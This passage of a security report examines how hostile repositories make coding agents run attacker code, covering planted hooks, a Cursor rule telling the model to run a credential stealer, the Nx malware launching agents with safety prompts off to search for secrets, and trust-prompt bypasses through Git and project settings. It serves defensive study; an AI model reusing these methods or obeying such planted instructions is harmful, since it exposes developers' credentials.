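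In a less serious omission, several npm commands that tidy or repair a project, including `prune`, `dedupe` and `audit fix`, ignored the allowlist until a fix in June 2026, the month before npm 12 came out. In each of these cases, the installer had a rule for scripts but could run a package's code by a route the rule didn't cover. Codex had a similar gap when it reviewed hooks separately but not local MCP servers.

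### Code that runs when the program loads it

Even a complete allowlist controls only the scripts that run during installation, an objection npm raised in 2016 to blocking scripts. A JavaScript program uses a package by importing it, which runs the top-level code in the package's main file before the program can call any of the package's functions. If that file imports other packages, their top-level code runs too.

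NodeSource's *npm v12 Blocks Install Scripts. So Why Aren't You Safe Yet?* explains that JavaScript runs a package's code when a program imports it, and that npm can't change this. npm has usually finished by the time the import happens. Blocking the import would make the package useless, so protection has to come from checking the package beforehand or restricting what the running program can access.

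A coding agent can import a package very soon after installing it, since an agent asked to fix a bug will often install the dependencies and run the tests straight away. Blocking install scripts still helps if the tests never load the malicious package, as with the extra dependencies in the axios and Mastra attacks.

### Who owns the allowlist

npm reads `allowScripts` only from the main project's `package.json` and ignores the same field in dependencies, so a package can't approve its own script. The proposal calls this "a consumer-side policy", because the project that uses the packages decides what they may do. That makes sense for developers working on their own project. They can review each script once, share the result and notice in code review when somebody adds an approval.

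The situation is different for someone who has just cloned a stranger's repository. Its `package.json` comes with an allowlist that the stranger wrote. When the user installs the project, npm runs the scripts on that list with the user's permissions and doesn't ask whether the user agrees. **The allowlist protects a project from its dependencies but does not protect a user from the project.**

The user's own list of trusted packages doesn't help much, because npm uses only the first list it finds, and it looks in the project's `package.json` before the user's settings. A short list in the user's home folder has no effect in a project that approves many more packages. A project can also include its own npm settings file, `.npmrc`. Chainguard's *How to Prepare for and Migrate to npm v12* explains how a team can use this file to restore all the behaviour that npm 12 turned off. The guide recommends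 this only as a temporary measure, but the author of a hostile repository could do the same.

A hostile author doesn't need to tamper with the list, however, because a project's own install scripts still run. The proposal exempts them from the new rule on the grounds that "they are under the developer's direct control". npm's *scripts*, the documentation for npm 11, lists seven kinds of script that a plain `npm install` can run from the project itself. npm 12 still runs these scripts, but it now runs the project's `preinstall` script before installing the dependencies. A stranger's repository can therefore run code through `npm install` even if it has no dependencies.

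pnpm works in much the same way. pnpm's *Scripts* says that `pnpm install` runs the project's own scripts, including a special one that starts before any dependency is installed. The user may not even have asked for an installation. By default, when someone runs one of the project's commands with `pnpm run`, pnpm first checks whether the dependencies are up to date and installs them if they aren't. A person or agent who only wanted to run the tests can start an installation this way.

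Both tools can also load code from other project files during installation. npm 12 looks for `.npm-extension`, which can adjust package descriptions, and pnpm has a similar file, `.pnpmfile.mjs`. npm's `--ignore-scripts` option disables both the scripts and `.npm-extension`. pnpm's equivalent disables the scripts but still runs `.pnpmfile.mjs`, so it doesn't fully protect a user who installs an untrusted project.

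A repository could turn npm scripts back on for a user who had disabled them in the `.npmrc` in their home folder, because a project's `.npmrc` normally overrides that file. An option typed on the command line overrides both. A repository's settings could likewise turn Claude Code's hooks back on, unless the user disables them on the command line.

pnpm takes a stricter view of a few other settings. It can reuse compiled packages from a shared server, and it uses cryptographic signatures to check where they came from. It refuses to take the server's address or the signing keys from a repository's settings, and accepts them only from the user's global configuration or environment. Its documentation gives the reason plainly: "A cloned repository is not a trust root". A repository that could choose the server might otherwise have the user's access token sent there.

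Yet pnpm reads the list of approved install scripts from the same repository file where it refuses those keys. The two choices are somewhat inconsistent, because an install script runs with the user's permissions and could often read the keys directly. Since version 12.11, the file can also hold approvals for agent skills bundled with packages. pnpm links approved skills into folders such as `.claude/skills`, where a coding agent can find them, so a repository's author can now approve additions to an agent's instructions as well as install scripts.

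A repository's hooks correspond to a project's own scripts, which npm 12 still runs, rather than to the dependency scripts it blocks. An agent that copied npm's rule exactly would therefore run every hook in a freshly cloned repository. An allowlist stored in the repository wouldn't prevent this, because whoever wrote the hooks could also approve them. The agent might also be able to approve hooks itself, since it normally edits project files. To protect the user, the list would have to be stored where neither the repository nor the model can change it, such as in the user's own settings if the agent program blocks the model from editing them.

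## How does a hostile script reach an agent, and has it happened?

An attacker can target someone through a repository's hooks just by changing a few files in a project that the victim will open. This requires no access to the victim's computer and no flaw in the agent. When the victim clones the project, starts a coding agent in the folder and accepts the trust prompt, the agent program runs the attacker's script with the victim's permissions. Attackers have planted such hooks since at least May 2026, nearly always alongside older ways of running code on developers' machines.

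### What the script can reach

A developer's computer is worth attacking mainly because of what it connects to. Microsoft (2026) describes attacks on job-seeking programmers that steal API tokens, cloud credentials, signing keys, cryptocurrency wallets and password-manager data, among other things. The same machines give access to source code, build systems and production servers. A script often doesn't need to break into any of these, because the developer is already signed in.

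A single stolen key can expose other people's work. Donenfeld and Vanunu tested what a thief could do with an Anthropic API key, which is tied to a storage area that a team may share. Anthropic let users download files that Claude had created but not files they had uploaded, so the researchers asked Claude to copy an uploaded file and then downloaded the copy. They concluded that a thief could read, replace or delete every file in the shared area.

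Publishing rights are even more dangerous, because they let the attacker reach people who never opened the original project. Shai-Hulud spread through npm this way.

### Five delivery routes

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the victim does | Known use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job test or sample project | A believable reason to open it | Clones, opens and trusts the project | Real attacks, through editor tasks |
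| Pull request that edits settings | A reviewer who overlooks the change | Merges it, or opens the branch in an agent | Researchers' scenario |
| Stolen collaborator account | A login or token that can change the repository | Clones or updates a project they already use | Real attacks, with agent hooks |
| Malicious package | Somebody who installs it | Later opens an altered project in an agent | Real malware, with agent hooks |
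| Folder with its Git data intact | A way to send files other than cloning | Opens the folder or commits to it | A real Git hook; agent flaws only in demonstrations |

### Job tests

The best-documented lure is the fake job interview. Microsoft traces a campaign called Contagious Interview back to at least December 2022. The attackers pose as recruiters for cryptocurrency trading firms or AI companies and hold a seemingly ordinary technical interview that includes a coding exercise. At first the victim had to run an npm package. In more recent cases the victim opens the project in Visual Studio Code, which asks whether to trust the author. If the victim agrees, the editor runs a repository task that downloads a backdoor. One of these projects was disguised as a blockchain game.

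The Hacker News (2026) says the Visual Studio Code version was discovered in December 2025 and describes the attackers as North Korean. Elastic, a security company, supports the link to Contagious Interview, citing similarities in code, behaviour and infrastructure. It also found that some victims had uploaded the projects to GitHub without realising what was in them, so a developer could find one without meeting a recruiter.

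A warning gives a job candidate little protection, because the candidate has to open the project to do the exercise, wants the job and is probably short of time. Microsoft advises companies to provide a separate, disposable environment for coding tests, which helps even when the candidate trusts the wrong person.

By September 2026 the campaign had compromised 30,000 devices and stolen at least $10.71 million in cryptocurrency, according to The Hacker News' *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (2026). These totals cover the whole campaign, so they don't show how many victims were infected through an editor task.

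Contagious Interview is strong evidence that people will trust a hostile project when they have a reason to, but weaker evidence about coding agents, because the editor ran the task and Microsoft describes no agent hooks. Still, an attacker would have to change very little to target agents. Datadog Security Labs used the same request in its own demonstrations, which involve cloning a project and opening it in an agent.

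### Folders sent as files

Git keeps a repository's settings and hooks, which can contain commands, in a hidden folder called `.git`. Cloning a repository doesn't copy the other person's settings or hooks, but a project received as a zip file or through a shared drive can include them.

A software engineer received such a project in July 2026. *I Inspected My Take-Home Interview Project. It Was a Whole Operation* (Appaji, 2026) describes a recruiter on LinkedIn who offered $10,000 to $15,000 a month and sent a take-home test as a zip file. The code was an ordinary Python web service with a clean dependency list. Appaji then listed the hidden files and found a Git hook that would download and run a program when somebody made a commit. The hook belonged to Git, not to an agent, but an agent that committed its work in that folder could have triggered it.

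Agents can also trigger code from `.git` without a commit, because many of them call Git at startup to see which files have changed. In *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, Heaton (2026) explains how the security company Manifold Security used a Git performance setting to do this. The company reported eight flaws in seven agents. Four of the flaws were still unfixed in September 2026, when The Hacker News covered them in *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). These were demonstrations, and neither account reports a victim.

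### Pull requests and stolen accounts

A hostile stranger can also propose a change to a legitimate project. Donenfeld and Vanunu warn of pull requests that combine a useful code change with a new settings file, which reviewers may skim because it looks routine. The attacker needs somebody to merge the change or to open the proposed branch in an agent while reviewing it. The second case is easy to overlook because the reviewer may be using the agent to check whether the code is safe.

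If a project lets collaborators push changes directly, an attacker with a collaborator's account can do so without review. This happened to Microsoft on 5 June 2026, as the Miasma worm spread. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reconstructs the attack on `Azure/durabletask`, a repository for software that manages long-running jobs. The attacker used a contributor's account that had already been involved in an attack on a related Python package on 19 May.

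The attacker's commit added five files. One was a 4.6-megabyte script that stole credentials, and each of the other four got a different tool to start it:

- Claude Code and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, each received a hook that ran when a session began.
- Visual Studio Code received a task that ran when the folder opened.
- Cursor received a written instruction telling its model to run the script as a setup step.

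Only Cursor's model had a chance to refuse. The commit message described a code change that the commit did not contain. The attacker also dated the commit March 2020 and marked it so that the project's automated checks would skip it.

Later that day, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. Kurmi documents the malicious commit only in `durabletask`, though some headlines could leave the impression that all 73 were infected. One of the disabled repositories held a tool that other projects used to deploy software, so the shutdown also stopped their deployments from working.

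Kurmi puts the wider campaign at more than 113 infected repositories, and *Configuration Files That Run Code*, by another security company, SafeDep, puts it at 121. SafeDep examined a commit to `mantine-datatable`, a library for displaying tables, and found the same four triggers plus a fifth, a replaced test command. An agent that ran `npm test` to check its work would have started the malware through an ordinary shell command. According to SafeDep, the attack relied on people accepting the trust prompts, or having trusted the folder before the malicious commit arrived, rather than on bypassing the prompts.

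Another worm combined a stolen account with a poisoned package on 4 August 2026. It started with keyv, a popular JavaScript library for storing data. Cycode reconstructed the sequence from public records:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | The attacker pushes a malicious commit to keyv's main branch |
| 09:04 | The attacker adds agent and editor hooks |
| 09:35 | A malicious version of keyv appears on npm |
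| 10:09 to 10:14 | Malicious versions of the related cacheable packages follow |

For half an hour, keyv's repository was dangerous to open while its npm package was still clean. Elastic confirms that the attacker planted a Claude Code hook that runs when a session starts and a Visual Studio Code task that runs when the folder is opened. No one has yet confirmed how the attacker got into the maintainer's account.

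npm 12 had come out less than four weeks earlier. By default it would have blocked keyv's install script but not the hooks. The attack doesn't show that criminals adopted hooks because of npm's new default, since Miasma had used them a month before npm 12 came out.

The worm's final size is disputed. Wiz (2026) counts more than 400 affected packages. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) reports that SafeDep had verified malicious versions of 79 packages, while the security company Aikido put the total at 868 or more. The Hacker News could not reproduce the larger counts from a complete public list. All three are counts of packages, not of repositories with hooks.

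Attackers were still using compromised repositories in October 2026. The Hacker News' *GhostAction Attackers Plant Credential Stealer Disguised as Font in 94 GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes malware that started through Visual Studio Code, so this case again involved the editor, not an agent hook.

### Packages that carry hooks

The clearest early record of malware that included an agent hook is *Malicious code in auth-javascript (npm)* (2026), published on 13 May as entry MAL-2026-3648 in OSV, a public database of software flaws and malicious packages. It describes three npm packages from one account. Each contained a program that stole credentials, which could be started by either an install script or a Claude Code hook that runs when a session begins. A later addition to the entry links auth-javascript to IronWorm, a campaign that also used stolen logins to alter victims' repositories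 and publish more packages.

SafeDep found the packages and published a fuller report, *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions*. It describes five packages that two accounts published within an hour. The packages imitated real software from Microsoft, the database company Supabase, and others, and some included a copy of the genuine code. The malicious program was built for Linux.

Both accounts say that the hook ran the program whenever a developer opened the affected project in Claude Code. That is doubtful for a normal installation. npm would have put the hook file in the package's own folder inside `node_modules`, but Claude Code reads shared settings from the project where the session starts. The hook would have run if someone had started Claude Code inside the package's folder or copied the file to the project's main folder. SafeDep's cleanup advice mentions such copying.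 Neither source documents a machine on which the hook ran, but the install script would have worked on any Linux machine where npm still ran such scripts by default.

Tenable, a security company, reports that Miasma and a related worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, search the developer's home folder for agents' settings files to add hooks to. A project that was clean when the developer cloned it can therefore become hostile after the developer installs an infected package elsewhere on the machine, and removing the package does not remove the hook.

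Mini Shai-Hulud also uses stolen access to add its settings files to other repositories. Backslash Security found that it commits them to every branch it can reach, so checking only a project's main branch would miss some of them. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* calls the worm the first real supply-chain attack designed to persist through agent sessions.

In a smaller case, users directly ran a malicious npm package. According to OSV's *Malicious code in claude-cup (npm)*, the package read passwords, access keys and command histories when first run and, once its hooks were in place, again each time Claude Code used a tool. An agent can use a tool dozens of times while fixing one bug, so the malware would have had many chances to collect a newly created key.

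### The Nx attack was different

Reports on coding-agent security often mention Nx, a JavaScript build tool with 4.6 million weekly downloads on npm. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions that used victims' own AI tools to look for secrets (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). The attack did not involve a hook declared by a repository.

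The attack began with a pull request, but the pull request didn't plant agent settings. BeyondMachines explains that Nx had introduced a flaw in its automated build process five days earlier. A specially written pull request title was enough to exploit the flaw and obtain the project's npm publishing token. The attacker used the token to publish eight malicious versions.

When a developer installed one of these versions, its install script checked whether the machine had Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon's Q. According to Snyk, the script started whichever agents it found with their safety prompts turned off and asked them to search the disk for sensitive files. The attacker's code was already running with the developer's permissions, so it could have searched the disk itself. Using an agent saved the attacker from writing a detailed search and made the activity look more like normal work.

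*The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025) cites figures from Wiz showing that about half of the compromised machines had at least one of these agents. Theft through the agents succeeded less than a quarter of the time, partly because the models refused suspicious requests, which they could not have done if the commands had run from a hook.

Blocking install scripts would have stopped the Nx attack at the first step, at least in the form the attacker used, but a coding agent that refused every repository hook would not have stopped it. The attack is therefore better evidence for npm's change of default than for a similar change in agents, although it shows that criminals had noticed how many developers keep an agent installed.

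### How often hooks have worked

Attackers have planted agent hooks in real projects, but how often agents have run them is unknown. The reports on Miasma and the keyv worm count repositories and packages, not the developers whose agents started the malware.

Such a count would be hard to produce. In `durabletask`, four tools could start the same script, and in the keyv attack an install script could also start the malware. The stolen credentials look the same whichever trigger the malware used. SafeDep notes that Claude Code's session-start hooks have printed nothing on screen since version 2.1.0, so victims may not know which trigger ran.

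One possible victim is the contributor whose account the attacker used against `durabletask`. Kurmi suggests that the contributor may have opened an infected repository in a coding tool after the May attack and lost new credentials. But the project may have failed to replace all the old credentials, or the attacker may have used somebody else's token and forged the contributor's name. Kurmi does not establish which happened.

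The known cases are few compared with the number of projects that use agents. SafeDep's 121 repositories would be less than 0.1% of the matches that Robbes and colleagues found for Claude Code's project folder. The comparison is rough, partly because their search took place eight months before Miasma. It also counts every repository equally, although a single popular one can expose thousands of developers.

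Past numbers may also be a poor guide to the future. Tenable reports that the full toolset behind the Miasma attacks is now public, so other groups can copy the method. Tenable traces the campaign to a developer's stolen credential that had sat in criminals' collections for seven weeks before anyone used it.

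## How has repository code run before the user agreed to it?

The hooks that attackers planted in 2026 normally ran only after someone accepted a trust prompt. Researchers have also found cases where a coding agent ran a repository's code before the user answered the prompt, or without showing it at all. In these cases, even careful users can't protect themselves by answering "no", because the code has already run or the prompt never appeared.

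The flaws come from what an agent does when it starts. It reads its settings, checks the current Git branch, looks for other tools on the machine and contacts the model's servers. Much of this involves files in the repository. The agent may act on a project settings file directly, or it may call another program, such as Git, which reads its own settings from the same folder. Either way, a command the repository's author chose can run with the user's permissions.

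A safe startup gets the user's approval before running a repository's code. According to Crosley's *The Repo Shouldn't Get to Vote on Its Own Trust*, Claude Code should first read the user's own settings, check whether the user has already trusted the folder, and ask if not. Only then should it read the project's settings and run its hooks. pnpm got a similar order wrong when it ran a Git package's preparation scripts before the stage where it checked the allowlist.

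### Three flaws that Check Point reported

The first flaw let a hook open a calculator once the user accepted the trust prompt. Donenfeld and Vanunu reported it on 21 July 2025. The problem was the prompt's statement that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", which seemed to mean that it would ask again before doing so.

Anthropic treated the problem as a misleading warning. According to its advisory in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), the old warning did not make clear that answering "yes" let Claude Code execute files without asking again. Version 1.0.87 changed the text, and Check Point dates the final fix to 26 August. Users then knew more about what they were accepting, but the hooks still ran as soon as they accepted.

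The new prompt also warned that the project's MCP servers could run commands. Donenfeld and Vanunu thought this would deter many victims, so they looked for a way to start a server without the user's agreement. They found two settings that approve MCP servers in advance, one for every server a project declares and one for servers on a list. Teams use them to spare each developer the same questions. Both settings took effect when placed in the project's own settings file, so a repository could declare a server and also approve it.

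When the researchers started Claude Code in a test project with one of these settings, the calculator opened on top of the unanswered trust prompt. They reported the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) reproduces the advisory published on 3 October. Since the fix, Claude Code doesn't start MCP servers until the user approves them, whatever the repository's settings contain. By contrast, npm still accepts approvals included in a stranger's project.

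The third flaw exposed the user's Anthropic API key without running any script. A project's settings can include environment variables, and one of these sets the address where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. Donenfeld and Vanunu set it to a monitoring program on their own machine. Before they had answered the trust prompt, Claude Code sent several requests, each containing their full API key in plain text. The requests also seemed to include file names and recent commit messages. A hostile repository could have directed all of this to an attacker's server.

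Check Point reported this on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic published it as CVE-2026-21852 the following January. The date of the fix is less clear. Donenfeld and Vanunu give 28 December, but Vulners' *Claude Code security vulnerabilities* lists only versions before 2.0.65 as affected, and the later version 2.0.71 was already out by 16 December. Since the fix, Claude Code makes no requests to the model's servers until the user has accepted the prompt, which also protects against any other setting that might redirect those requests.

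### Git settings and the credential helper

Sonar researcher Yaniv Nizry logged every file that Claude Code opened and every command it ran before the trust prompt. One command was `git status`, which lists changed files. Nizry writes in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that he recognised it from earlier flaws in code editors.

Git can be slow to find changed files in a large project, so it has a setting, `core.fsmonitor`, that names a helper program to speed up the search. Git reads this setting from the repository's hidden `.git` folder and runs whatever program it names. Claude Code had run only a read-only Git command, but the repository's author could choose what program that command would start.

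Version 2.0.34, released on 5 November 2025, stopped running `git status` before the prompt. Nizry then examined version 2.0.50 and found that five other Git commands still ran early. Turning one of these into an attack took several attempts:

- Git can send its output to a separate viewing program, but only in an interactive terminal, which Claude Code didn't provide.
- Git can use an outside program to compare files, but Claude Code had asked only for the files' names.
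- Git can also use an outside program to check the signatures on commits, and the repository's settings can choose that program. This one worked.

Nizry also found that Claude Code ran a project's credential helper at startup, before the user had agreed to anything. Some hooks could also run before the user agreed. These flaws did not depend on Git, because Claude Code was reading its own settings file. Anthropic had fixed all of Nizry's findings by 16 December 2025, in version 2.0.71.

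Other people had already reported similar flaws. Claude Code used to check which version of the package manager Yarn was installed, and that check made Yarn load plugins from the project. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), this was fixed in version 1.0.39. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59041* (2025) describes another flaw, in which Claude Code copied the user's e-mail address from the repository's Git settings into a shell command, and the shell could treat a specially written address as a command. Anthropic fixed that in version 1.0.105.

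### Code editors had the same problem

Nizry traces the `git status` flaw back to Visual Studio Code before version 1.63.1 (CVE-2021-43891) and the JetBrains editors before version 2021.3.1 (CVE-2022-24346). These editors also ran Git in a newly opened folder before the user decided whether to trust it.

Visual Studio Code introduced its trust prompt in June 2021, several versions before this fix. Crosley presents the editor as the model for agents to copy and claims that it has had no flaw of this kind since the prompt appeared, but CVE-2021-43891 contradicts that claim. The editor's later behaviour is still a good model. According to *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), Visual Studio Code fixed the flaw by not running Git until the user trusts the folder.

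In March 2022, the security researcher Justin Steven published *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, a detailed account of the problem. He writes that he started from the view that settings like this one are features of Git, and that any tool that runs Git unasked in an untrusted repository is at fault. Git's security team seemed to agree, which left each editor, and later each agent, to protect its own users.

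### When the repository influences the trust check

In two flaws from the spring of 2026, the repository's files affected whether Claude Code showed the trust prompt at all.

The first is CVE-2026-33068. Claude Code has a permission mode that skips the usual questions about the model's commands. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) describes how the program chose its mode, partly from the project's settings, before it decided whether to show the trust prompt. If those settings selected the mode that skips questions, the user saw neither the trust prompt nor the later approval requests. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.53 and disclosed it in March.

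CVE-2026-40068 involved Git worktrees, which give one repository several working folders. A small file in the Git data links each worktree to the main repository. Claude Code followed that file when it checked whether a folder was trusted, so a developer who had trusted the main folder didn't have to approve each worktree separately.

But Claude Code did not check that the file was genuine, so a hostile repository could use it to point to another folder the user had already trusted. Claude Code would then skip the prompt and immediately run the repository's hooks. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) notes that the victim had to clone the repository and start Claude Code in it, and that the attacker had to know or guess a trusted path.

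Crosley thinks a trusted path would often be easy to guess. On Crosley's machine, Claude Code had stored trust for 18 paths, including a general `Projects` folder like those many developers have. But the full path to such a folder usually includes the user's account name, so the attack would work better against a chosen victim than against many strangers.

Rapid7 lists versions 2.1.63 through 2.1.83 as affected, so the flaw appeared after Anthropic fixed the first one in 2.1.53. A third flaw, CVE-2026-55607, also involved worktrees and lasted from version 2.1.38 to 2.1.162, according to Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026), so it was present when both earlier flaws were fixed.

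### GitSpawn

Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven coding agents on 1 September 2026, under the name GitSpawn. Most of them used the same file-monitoring setting that Nizry had found in Claude Code.

| Agent | When the repository's command ran | Fix, as of 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at startup | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Version 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review command | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | None in version 2.1.252 |
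| Codex | While Codex collected information about the repository | Version 0.131.0 of the command-line program |
| Cursor | During background calls to Git | Patched |
| goose | When the user started a code review, before any contact with the model | Version 1.44.0 |
| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | None in version 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code | Before the user had signed in | None in version 0.22.3 |
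| Grok Build | On the user's first keystroke | None in version 1.0.13 |

Codex runs the model's commands in a sandbox, which enforces limits on what a process can reach. The sandbox didn't help here because the agent program itself had called Git. According to OpenAI's description in *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), the repository's program ran outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt.

An ordinary clone avoids this problem because Git doesn't copy the other person's local settings, either during cloning or in later updates. An attacker has to deliver the malicious folder as files, as with the zip archive in Appaji's job interview.

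This makes GitSpawn harder to exploit than the flaws in Claude Code's own settings files, which come with every clone. A different flaw in Cursor also worked through a clone. When loading a project, Cursor looked for the Git program in several places, including the project's main folder, so a repository could supply a file for Cursor to run as Git. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Cursor had not fixed this flaw, seven months after the security company Mindgard first raised it.

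The GitSpawn flaws were not hard to find. Manifold reported them between 26 June and 20 July 2026, and paddo notes that vendors closed five of the eight reports as duplicates. Four of those vendors' decisions still left users waiting or uninformed to differing degrees. In the clearest case, Grok Build, the developer xAI closed the report as a duplicate of an earlier one it had classed as "informative", and the flaw was still there in September.

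Hermes Agent's developers did not respond to six messages from Manifold but merged a fix on 2 September, the day after publication. HOL's *CVE-2026-71963* reported at the time that no numbered release included the fix yet. VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* identifies the same code change as the fix. On 9 September, grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* still listed Qwen Code and Grok Build as unpatched, but it took their status from Manifold's table without retesting them.

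It is less clear whether Anthropic has fixed the flaw in the cloud review command. grith, which sells a security tool for agents, searched the program files of Claude Code 2.1.263, 2.1.265 and 2.1.266. It found text that switches off the file-monitoring setting and Git's own hooks, and concluded that Anthropic had added this protection after 2.1.252. But the review command's flaw involves a different Git setting, which Manifold has not named, so those changes may not fix it. Digital Matters still described the flaw as unresolved on 28 September.

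There is better evidence that the startup flaw is closed. paddo made a harmless test repository whose monitoring program would write to a file if it ran, then started Claude Code 2.1.259 there non-interactively. Claude Code did not trigger the write, but an ordinary `git status` in the same folder did, which showed that the test worked.

### Why the fault came back

Corgea's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code* lists 27 published flaws in Claude Code. At least six let a repository run code, leak data or bypass the trust prompt before the user had agreed. The list omits CVE-2026-55607, so the real number is higher.

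Version 2.0.34 stopped one Git command from running before the user agreed, and version 2.0.71 dealt with the others that Nizry had reported. But according to The Hacker News, Manifold found that version 2.1.193, released on 25 June 2026, again ran the program named in the repository's file-monitoring setting at startup. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.196, within three days of Manifold's report.

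According to Nizry, the December 2025 fixes moved risky actions to after the trust prompt. This protects users from the actions Anthropic knew about, but a developer could still add another Git call at startup a few months later, perhaps for a purpose unrelated to security, such as displaying the branch name.

paddo argues that Anthropic later relied on a different method, removing dangerous settings separately in each place where Claude Code calls Git. The cloud review command arrived in version 2.1.111, after the December fixes, and its Git calls did not remove the setting that Manifold used. This is an outsider's reading of Manifold's report, not an account from Anthropic's engineers, but it fits the order of events. paddo also read the public release notes for 2.0.34, 2.1.196 and every later version up to early September, and found no mention of Git or the trust prompt. Anthropic's developers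 may have had internal notes, but people outside the company could not have learned from the release notes what to test.

Removing dangerous settings one at a time is also difficult because Git has so many. OpenAI disclosed three flaws in Codex on the day GitSpawn appeared, each involving a different Git setting. Hermes Agent had seven features that called Git automatically. Its developers tested ten ways for a repository to run code through those calls and had to block them all. For commands that display changes to files, they needed two protections because neither was enough alone.

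Since 2022, Git has had a safety option that refuses certain repositories hidden inside other projects, but it does not solve the problem. grith tried the option on an ordinary project folder with a hostile monitoring setting, and the program named in that setting still ran. It did not run when grith switched off the setting for that command. Users can't reliably switch it off once for every project, because a repository's local settings override their general ones.

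A stronger design would wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before reading any project file or calling Git. The user would lose very little. The agent mainly needs the branch name and the list of changed files to describe the project to the model, and it doesn't need to contact the model until the user has agreed.

Crosley counts nine kinds of project file that Claude Code reads when it first loads a project, and argues that none of them should affect the trust decision. The decision should depend only on the folder's path, the user's answer and a record stored outside the repository. A folder should not inherit trust from another, even if this means a few more prompts for people who use worktrees.

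Crosley also proposes an automatic test for this rule. The agent's developers would keep a deliberately hostile project containing a marked file, and the test would fail if the agent read that file before showing the prompt. The test could catch a new startup action even if the developer who added it didn't know about the earlier flaws. It would also have to monitor Git and other programs the agent starts, since several of the flaws came from them.

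Even if the agent runs nothing until the user answers, calling Git afterwards can still be unsafe. A user may trust a project because they want its formatting hook, without knowing that its Git settings can also start programs. The agent still needs to switch off those settings after a "yes", but if it misses one, the user has at least had the chance to refuse.

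## What does trusting a folder allow in today's agents?

When a user accepts the trust prompt, a coding agent applies the repository's settings and may immediately run some of the commands in them. Agents differ in how much they tell the user beforehand and in which commands they ask about again before running. The prompt comes from code editors, where accepting it originally allowed less.

### Where the trust prompt came from

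Until June 2021, Visual Studio Code warned about risky features one at a time. Its notebook add-on, for example, warned that JavaScript inside a document could run. ESLint, which checks JavaScript for mistakes, could run a project's code as soon as the project loaded, so its warning was a dialog that blocked the window. Chris Dias (2021), a member of the editor's team, compared this approach to Whack-a-Mole. Each newly discovered risk led to another prompt, worded slightly differently, and none covered the whole project.

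Workspace Trust replaced those prompts with a single question about whether the user trusts the people who wrote the files in the folder. Dias explains that the editor can't determine whether code is malicious or where it came from, but the user usually knows whether it came from an employer, a friend or a stranger. According to Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust Extension Guide*, the feature guards against unintended code execution when someone opens a project. A user who answers "no" can still read and edit the files in Restricted Mode, which turns off features that might run the project's code.

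In the team's first design, the editor opened new folders in Restricted Mode, showed a small icon, and asked about trust only when a feature needed it. Test users overlooked the icon and ignored the notice. Some thought they had broken the editor and spent the session trying to repair it. The team therefore changed the editor to ask as soon as a folder opens. To make up for the interruption, they let users trust a parent folder and everything inside it with one click.

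By December 2026 the editor had returned to something close to the quieter design. According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, a new folder now opens in Restricted Mode with a banner at the top, and the editor doesn't ask about trust on opening unless the user turns that prompt on. Dias had set up a personal copy this way in 2021. Restricted Mode now also disables AI agents, so a developer can look through a stranger's project without deciding whether to trust it, but must trust it before using an agent there.

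Trusting a folder in the editor also allows more than it did in 2021. Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that once the user trusts a project, its MCP servers can start without a separate prompt. Someone who trusted a folder years ago to get its code checker working has, in effect, also trusted any MCP servers the folder declares today.

### Five agents compared

On 7 May 2026 the security company Adversa AI published *TrustFall*, a comparison of the trust prompts in four terminal agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub's Copilot CLI. It reports that all four started a project's MCP servers as soon as the user accepted the prompt, and preselected "yes", so pressing Enter accepted it. The table combines these results with the vendors' documentation and Datadog Security Labs' tests of Codex.

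| Agent | What the prompt tells the user | Lists what will start? | Preselected answer | What starts after "yes" | What needs a second approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks whether the user created or trusts the project | No | Yes | Hooks, and MCP servers that the project's settings approve | The project's other MCP servers |
| Codex | Warns users to open only repositories they trust | Only hooks, in a separate review | Not reported | Local MCP servers | Hooks |
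| Gemini CLI | Warns about the project's MCP servers | Yes | Trust | MCP servers | Nothing before the servers start |
| Copilot CLI | Asks about trusting the folder in general terms | No | Yes | MCP servers | Nothing before the servers start |
| Cursor CLI | Warns about MCP servers | No | Trust | MCP servers | Nothing before the servers start |

In an interactive session, Claude Code has a separate approval prompt for servers declared in `.mcp.json`, according to Anthropic's documentation. Adversa AI's summary can give the impression that every project server starts once the folder is trusted, but the servers in its test skipped the prompt because the repository's own settings file had approved them.

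Gemini CLI gives the user the most information. According to its *Trusted Folders*, the program scans the folder before asking whether to trust it, and lists its custom commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and any settings that would override the user's own. It also flags especially risky settings, such as one that turns off the sandbox. If the user declines, Gemini CLI still runs, but it ignores the project's settings and doesn't connect to any MCP servers. It also asks before using any tool, even if the user normally approves tools automatically.

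However, an August 2026 version of the same documentation describes the whole feature as off by default. A user who has never turned it on would presumably see no prompt, and the project's settings would load anyway. Adversa AI doesn't mention having to turn it on, so the documentation may be out of date. Anyone who relies on the prompt should check that it appears.

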